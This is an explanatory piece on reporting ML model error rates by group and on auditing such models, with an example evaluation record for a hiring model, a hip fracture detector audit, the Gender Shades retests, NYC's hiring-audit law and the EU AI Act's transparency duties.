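record_id: hiring-model-1.2/interview-test/2026-11-16
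model: {name: hiring-model, version: "1.2"}
evaluator: {name: Example Hiring Ltd, relationship: first_party}
test_data:
  name: interview-applications
  version: "2026-10"
  labels: recruiters' decisions on who is qualified
threshold: 0.5
interval_method: 95% Wilson, separate for each rate

overall_accuracy:
  {correct: 1020, cases: 1100, rate: 0.927, interval: [0.910, 0.941]}

groups:
  - name: domestic degree
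    definition: highest degree is from the hiring country
    cases: 1000
    counts: {TP: 470, FN: 30, FP: 25, TN: 475}
    false_positive_rate:  {rate: 0.050, interval: [0.034, 0.073]}
    false_negative_rate:  {rate: 0.060, interval: [0.042, 0.084]}
    false_discovery_rate: {rate: 0.051, interval: [0.034, 0.073]}
    false_omission_rate:  {rate: 0.059, interval: [0.042, 0.084]}

  - name: foreign degree
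    definition: highest degree is from any other country
    cases: 100
    counts: {TP: 30, FN: 10, FP: 15, TN: 45}
    false_positive_rate:  {rate: 0.250, interval: [0.158, 0.372]}
    false_negative_rate:  {rate: 0.250, interval: [0.142, 0.402]}
    false_discovery_rate: {rate: 0.333, interval: [0.214, 0.479]}
    false_omission_rate:  {rate: 0.182, interval: [0.102, 0.303]}

known_gaps:
  - only 15 qualified women with foreign degrees
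  - no results by age or disability
  - no check of whether recruiters agree with one another
```

Software can check much of this record, though it cannot determine from the record whether the recruiters judged the applicants correctly. It can check that the four counts in each group add up to that group's number of cases, and that the two groups add up to 1,100. It can also recalculate every rate and interval from the counts, and confirm that 945 correct decisions in one group and 75 in the other give an overall accuracy of 92.7%. If the company later changes the threshold to 0.3, comparing the old and new records will show the change beside the new error rates.

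A person has to fill in the "known gaps" field, and it is probably the easiest one to neglect. A format could require the developer to write "none known" instead of leaving the field empty, which would at least make the claim explicit.

This record would fail validation in Every Eval Ever, which doesn't allow new top-level fields such as "groups". The company could instead enter each group's error rates as separate results, with their own sample sizes and intervals, and put the group's definition in a free-text field. But another company might call the same group "international graduates", and software wouldn't match the two sets of results. A shared format for disaggregated evaluation needs standard fields for the factor, the group, its definition and the source of the group labels. Every Eval Ever's maintainers could add these in a new version, which the format allows for, without changing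 old records.

Another solution is to include each applicant's group in the companion file for individual cases, so that outsiders could calculate their own breakdowns. Publishing the group for each case is clearly the best option for a test of mathematics questions, but it could expose job applicants' personal information, so the company may have to publish only the group totals.

### Form-filling, competing standards and validity

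One objection to structured records is that they reward people for filling in forms. The completeness score is vulnerable to this because it gives all 28 fields equal weight, so adding a licence can raise the score as much as explaining a benchmark's limitations. None of the fields that Evaluation Cards imports is for results by group, so a benchmark can have a very high score without such results. In its guide for developers, the EvalEval Coalition presents the signals as a checklist and points out that "even modest disclosure stands out".

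Reuel and colleagues recognise that developers may present a high score as proof of a good evaluation. They try to discourage this by giving no grades and setting no pass mark. They also reduce paperwork by importing data automatically. A harness already records the temperature and the answer limit, so a converter can copy them. This works well for settings, but a person still has to decide which groups matter and disclose which ones the developer failed to test.

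Another objection is that every new standard fragments reporting further. Reuel and colleagues compare Evaluation Cards with 15 earlier formats and tools, including audit cards, and Hugging Face alone has two formats for results. Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) propose yet another, ReproEvalCard. They have a good reason, since 75% of the 55 papers they examined lacked information on how the researchers controlled randomness. But a developer who wants to follow all the advice now has to enter many of the same facts several times.

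Every Eval Ever reduces this problem by translating existing formats, so people can keep using them. It has converters for the output of three widely used harnesses and many leaderboards. But translation can't recover facts the original format left out. A result in Hugging Face's newer format has no sample size, so the converted record won't have one either. For results by group, adding a few fields to an existing format would therefore be more useful than creating another card.

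The most serious objection is that a complete record can describe a bad test. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the answers with HELM's official records. On one reasoning test, the official records for the model Pythia contained only empty answers, each scored zero. When the researchers ran the model themselves, it produced answers and scored low, but above zero. The official records were well structured, but the zeros came from a technical fault. On another test, the two sets of records covered different questions because the rows of the dataset had changed order.

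The companion file revealed both faults, which is a strong argument for publishing individual answers where privacy allows. Other faults can't be detected from a record. Labels based on missed diagnoses, for example, stay wrong however carefully the developer documents them. A "verified" badge from Hugging Face confirms how a test was run but doesn't show that the test measures anything useful. The EvalEval Coalition tells policymakers that its site doesn't replace an audit but does show how easily someone could audit a claim.

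## From a developer's card to an audit

However well a developer documents its results, someone still has to check them, decide whether they are good enough and act if they aren't. Audits are supposed to do this, although people disagree about which examinations count as audits.

### The dispute over the word

Barocas and colleagues reserve the word "audit" for official examinations with agreed roles and expectations, so they don't use it for a comparison between groups. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) quote a software engineering standard that defines an audit as an independent evaluation of whether products and processes conform to regulations, standards and plans. By that definition, a results table alone can't be an audit, because it doesn't include the requirements the results should meet.

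Many researchers use "audit" more broadly. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, call *Gender Shades* "the first algorithmic audit" of gaps by gender and skin type, although the companies had not agreed to be tested. Social scientists also run audit studies without asking permission, for example by sending employers matching job applications under different names and comparing the replies.

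A strict definition of "audit", which requires everyone's agreement, is more useful to a buyer than one that covers any test, because the buyer needs to know which standard the product met and who chose it. Under the looser definition, a company can advertise its product as "audited" after someone has run one dataset through it. The strict definition lets a company avoid an audit by refusing, but tests it didn't agree to can still be valuable under another name.

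### An internal audit, stage by stage

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, propose a procedure for employees to audit a product before its launch. They illustrate it with an invented consultancy with two clients. One wants a smile detector to trigger the camera in photo booths, and the other wants a tool to screen for child abuse.

In the **scoping** stage, the auditors ask what the product is for and whom it could hurt, and they barely touch the software. The product team supplies the product's requirements and confirms the ethical principles it has to meet, so that the auditors can judge the product against them. A review board that includes outside experts and people from marginalised groups considers whether the company should build the product at all.

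**Mapping** covers the people and parts involved. The auditors record who contributed what, interview the engineers and start a *failure modes and effects analysis*, which lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. The photo booth might never take a picture of some autistic people, or of people from cultures where smiling in a formal portrait is unusual. A false positive from the child abuse tool could separate a family, and a false negative could leave a child injured or dead. Raji and colleagues say that choosing which of these errors to reduce is a question of values, so the auditors should get the team to state its values.

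In the third stage, **artifact collection**, the auditors use a checklist to gather the model card, a *datasheet* describing how the training and test data came about, and the design documents. If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or make the product team write it.

In their photo booth example, Raji and colleagues reuse the smile detector card from Mitchell and colleagues. That card reports results only by age and gender, so it can't help with the failures identified during mapping. Auditors also have to check what they collect. The example lists CelebA, the celebrity photo dataset behind the smile detector, as 85.8% darker-skinned and 14.2% lighter-skinned, but the two figures are probably swapped.

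Results by group belong mainly to the **testing** stage, where Barocas and colleagues also place disaggregated evaluation. The auditors run their own tests, starting with the most serious risks from the failure analysis. They try the child abuse screening tool on profiles of varied families and check whether it has learned to associate race or poverty with abuse. For the smile detector, they look for faces it misclassifies. They then rank the risks by likelihood and severity.

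In the final stage, **reflection**, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage and agree on a plan with the engineers. The photo booth company could retrain its model on more varied faces. It could also leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on, a remedy that nobody would find by looking at error rates. The child abuse tool might have to be cancelled. The auditors file all the documents together and write a summary report.

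The procedure doesn't specify how large a gap is too large. Raji and colleagues note that engineers will ask "how close to parity is necessary" and suggest that the field could develop limits like those in safety engineering. They concede that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit. Because both clients are invented, the paper can't show how often a real company would cancel a profitable product on its auditors' advice.

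### A hip fracture detector

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts the five stages to hospitals. Its main example comes from *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, in which Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) audited a model for finding hip fractures in X-rays. The model's developers had trained it on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia.

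The auditors first defined the model's intended use. If the model found a fracture, an orthopaedic team would admit the patient and book any further scans needed. The hoped-for benefits were faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans.

They then listed possible failures and gave each a *risk priority number*, which normally combines scores for severity, occurrence (how often the failure would happen) and how likely staff would be to catch it in time. The hip fracture audit scored only severity and occurrence, each from 1 to 4, because staff couldn't easily catch most of the failures. A severity score of 4 meant possible injury or death. An occurrence score of 4 meant several times a day, and a score of 1 meant no more than once in six months.

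Suppose a missed fracture scores 4 for severity and 2 for occurrence, while an unnecessary scan scores 2 and 3. If the auditors multiply the scores, as engineers usually do, the missed fracture ranks first, with 8 points to 6. Liu and colleagues warn against using this total as a pass mark. It is meant for ranking risks, so that auditors know where to spend their time.

The main test used 200 X-rays with a fracture and 200 without. The model had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists, and made 10 errors. The auditors looked in three ways for groups of cases where the model performed poorly. They divided patients by age and sex, had a radiologist define types of fracture in advance, and checked all 10 errors for a pattern. They also tested the model separately on X-rays from Stanford.

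| Cases | How the auditors chose them | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole main test | Random sample from the emergency department | 400 | 2.5% errors, AUC 0.994 |
| Patients over 80 | Named in advance | 225 | AUC 0.988 |
| Subtle fractures | Named in advance | 9 | AUC 0.964 |
| Abnormal bones or joints | Found by reviewing errors | 6 | 50% errors |
| Stanford patients | Another hospital | 81 | AUC 0.980, but only 75.0% of fractures found |

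The results for the groups named in advance were not alarming. The radiologists also did slightly worse on the oldest patients than overall. Subtle fractures were the only type on which they beat the model, with an AUC of 0.982, but there were only nine such fractures.

The review of errors was more productive. The radiologist noticed that several of the misread hips had abnormal bones, for example from Paget's disease. The auditors then searched all 400 X-rays for such cases and found six, three of which the model had misread. The 95% Wilson interval for that error rate runs from 19% to 81%, so even the low end is far above the overall rate. But the auditors noticed the group because of its errors and had no new cases to test, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues rightly describe the finding as exploratory.

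The review also found that the model missed a badly displaced fracture, an error no doctor would expect because people find such fractures easy to see. This case supports Liu and colleagues' argument that auditors should look for the worst mistake a system could make instead of its best performance.

The Stanford result is the most worrying. The AUC barely changed, so the model still ranked fractures above healthy hips almost perfectly, but its scores were lower at Stanford. At the Adelaide threshold of 0.62, it found 75.0% of the fractures, down from 95.5%, a drop that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say would make it clinically unusable. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 raised the detection rate to 97.4%, with false alarms on about 12% of healthy hips. Any hospital outside Adelaide would have been unable to see this problem from a model card that reported only the AUC.

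Developers can respond to such findings by retraining the model, moving the threshold or narrowing the intended use. A hospital usually can't change the model, but it can have a doctor check certain cases, stop using the model for some patients or stop using it altogether. For this detector, the auditors suggested monitoring patients with deformed hips and excluding them if further cases confirmed the failure. Liu and colleagues point out that exclusion can create a two-tier service, where some groups get no benefit from a tool that works for everyone else.

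The audit was also incomplete, because the hospital had no data on race or ethnicity. The model may perform poorly for some racial or ethnic groups, and the auditors had no way to check.

### Testing companies that didn't ask for it

*Gender Shades* tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, none of which had commissioned it. The companies received the results in December 2017, and the public learned their names in February 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same portraits and added Amazon and Kairos.

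| Company | Named in the first study | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error for everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, and overall error fell too, so the companies didn't have to sacrifice overall accuracy to narrow the gap. In 2018, Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was close to what IBM's and Face++'s had been before they were named.

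This is fairly good evidence that publicity works. It isn't conclusive, because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The named companies also received detailed results before publication, and a private report might have been enough for some of them, though the fear of being the only one not to improve was probably a stronger incentive.

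Lower error on the same test doesn't guarantee the same improvement elsewhere. A company could use the published study's description of the portraits to rebuild the collection and tune its software to it. Companies can also choose how to report a retest. IBM counted only predictions made with more than 99% confidence when it announced an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%.

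Barocas and colleagues report that, after the study, one of the three companies stopped developing face analysis systems and another refused to sell face recognition to American police departments. They also credit the study with prompting legislation.

### Who should do the examining?

Insiders can see more, and outsiders are easier to believe. Barocas and colleagues and Raji and colleagues describe the differences in similar terms:

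| | Developer's own staff | Outsiders without the developer's help |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Training data, earlier versions and separate components | Usually only the outputs, and sometimes not even those |
| Knowledge | How the parts fit together and what the product is for | Expertise or perspectives that the developer may lack |
| Independence | They depend on the company | They have less reason to protect it |
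| Timing | They can test before launch | They usually test after people have started using the product |
| Publication | The company decides, and often publishes nothing | They can publish what they find |

Liu and colleagues argue that an auditor who can submit new cases and see the outputs gets most of the benefit of having the model itself. This is true for measuring error rates by group, as the retest of face classifiers showed, but less so for finding out why those rates differ, since the cause may lie in the training data, or for checking whether the company ignored a warning from its own engineers.

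Auditors can also be more or less independent. As Barocas and colleagues note, one of the two researchers behind *Gender Shades* worked for a company whose classifier they were testing. Nothing suggests that this softened the results, but readers should know about it. An outside firm that depends on the developer for its fee and its next contract may be less independent than an academic who works part-time for the developer.

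The best arrangement is probably for outsiders to test a product before launch, with the developer's cooperation and the right to publish their findings. The developer can provide access and explain the system, while the outsiders choose the tests. Today access to commercial models is mostly voluntary, so a company can withdraw it from an auditor whose questions it dislikes.

### Audit cards

Because an audit's credibility depends on these arrangements, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that auditors describe them in a standard format. Auditors should report six features, justifying their choices and stating their assumptions and limitations throughout. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to 2025, giving each feature 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for thorough reporting.

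| Feature | What auditors should report | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Their expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The goal and scope, and what would make the results out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | What they could see, and their time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the company chose them, who paid and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
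| Review | Who checked the work, and how readers can ask for corrections | 1.10 |

The reports described the test itself best and the evaluators' relationship with the developer worst. Only seven gave any information about access or resources, and only three about integrity. Those three mostly described the contracts of people hired to provide human results for comparison, not the evaluators' contracts. No report stated when its results would expire, for example after substantial retraining or a change in how people use the model.

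Most of the 20 were developers' own papers and system cards, which readers wouldn't expect to resemble an audit. Outside organisations did no better on integrity, with all seven reports from Apollo Research, METR and government AI institutes scoring zero. Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, so these organisations may have had good answers, but readers couldn't tell from the reports.

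The rules aren't much help. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, 8 called for information about integrity and 2 for information about access. The researchers admit that filling in a card takes time auditors are already short of, and that what an auditor writes there is hard to verify. But a regulator or court could at least hold the auditor accountable for a false statement on a card.

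### New York's hiring law

New York City has tried to make audits compulsory. Its Local Law 144 of 2021, which took effect in 2023, covers software that employers use to help decide whom to hire or promote. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers must get an independent "bias audit" every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the software, or face fines.

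The central number in these audits is the *impact ratio*. For software that selects candidates, the city's rules define it as

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

For software that only scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group who score above the median. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and their intersections, but not age or disability.

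The hiring model from the earlier example shows what this number misses. Suppose that its two groups were categories in the law:

| | Applicants | Flagged for interview | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Qualified applicants missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1,000 | 495 | 49.5% | 1.00 | 6% |
| Group 2 | 100 | 45 | 45.0% | 0.91 | 25% |

The model misses a quarter of the qualified applicants in group 2, but its impact ratio is still 0.91 because it also flags 15 unqualified people from that group. This is above 0.8, the level below which American regulators have long suspected possible discrimination as a rule of thumb, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

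A perfect model would have a worse impact ratio. In the example, 50% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 are qualified, so a model that flagged exactly those people would have a ratio of 0.80. The ratio compares how often the software selects people from each group and does not measure whether those are the right people.

Selection rates are still useful because auditors can calculate them without knowing who was qualified. Error rates require that knowledge, and employers rarely find out whether the people they rejected were qualified. If employers use recruiters' judgements as labels instead, those labels carry the recruiters' prejudices. Selection rates can show that a group is selected less often even when every label is biased against it. They work well as a warning sign, but an audit should also include error rates wherever the employer has trustworthy labels.

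The rules also leave much to the auditor. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they don't settle how the auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Auditors can exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if the published results disclose this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the reliability of the data, the choice of metrics and the range of groups among the law's problems. Their company sells auditing software, so they have an interest in more demanding rules, but the hiring example supports their concern about metrics.

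### Compliance and enforcement

Few employers seem to publish these audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, since it applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, but an employer with a poor result may be more inclined to conclude that the law doesn't apply.

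The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and the New York State Comptroller examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one.

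The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their software nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). These are the employers a regulator most needs to find. Applicants can't be relied on to report them, because they often don't know that software screened them. A regulator could instead require every large employer to state whether it uses such software, and treat failing to do so as a violation.

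New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) now requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, including hiring software, to supply instructions for use. These must include the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. This comes close to legally requiring the results table in a model card.

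It requires a better measure than New York's impact ratio, because a hiring model that misses a quarter of the qualified people in one group performs badly for that group, whatever its selection rate. It is weaker in other ways. The provider writes the instructions itself, and they go to the organisations that use the system, not to job applicants. The article doesn't specify the groups, the error rates or a minimum number of test cases. The phrase "when appropriate" also lets a provider argue that a breakdown wasn't needed.

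Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for hiring software and most other high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers should check the amended timetable for their type of system. They would be wise to start collecting group labels well before their deadline, since adding them to an existing test set can take months.

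### Turning results into action

An audit changes little if the company can decide afterwards that any result is acceptable. Liu and colleagues recommend *hard stop thresholds*, minimum performance levels that everyone concerned agrees on in advance. If a system falls below one, the hospital immediately stops using it.

Before testing, the company with the hiring model could decide that the model must not miss more than 10% of qualified applicants in any group. Group 1 would pass because its whole 95% interval is below 10%, and group 2 would fail because its whole interval is above 10%. The company also needs a rule for intervals that include 10%, such as testing more applicants and having recruiters read every application from that group in the meantime. A limit on each group's error rate is safer than a limit on the gap between the groups' rates, which the company could meet by making the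 model worse for group 1.

Someone has to apply the rule. In Raji and colleagues' scheme, the auditors record each person's role in the project so they know whom to ask later. Liu and colleagues note that the Australian and New Zealand college of radiologists recommends that each imaging department appoint a radiologist to audit its AI systems regularly. That person needs the authority to switch a system off. Otherwise the decision may go unsettled, as it did at the fraud detection company that left its dispute over false alarms to its customers.

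Results also go out of date. New York's annual audit could miss a model that the vendor retrains a week later, and the hip fracture detector failed in a new hospital even though the model had not changed. Owners should repeat the tests by group after each update and whenever the threshold, the equipment or the population changes. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends planning this monitoring before a medical device goes on sale. It also recommends reporting results by scanner manufacturer and image quality as well as by age and gender, because a new machine can harm performance as easily as a new group of patients.

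Monitoring will still miss some failures, particularly in hiring. A company soon notices when its model sends an unqualified person to interview, but it never meets the qualified people the model rejected. Those people need to know that software was involved, have somewhere to complain, and get an answer from a human who can reopen the application. The company should log each complaint with the model version and, if the applicant agrees, the group they belong to. Most people never complain, so complaints can't be used to calculate an error rate, but several from the same group are a good reason to run a new test.

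Hospitals have a similar source of evidence in near misses, where a doctor catches the model's mistake in time. Liu and colleagues want hospitals to report these as well, because another hospital using the same model may not have a doctor checking.
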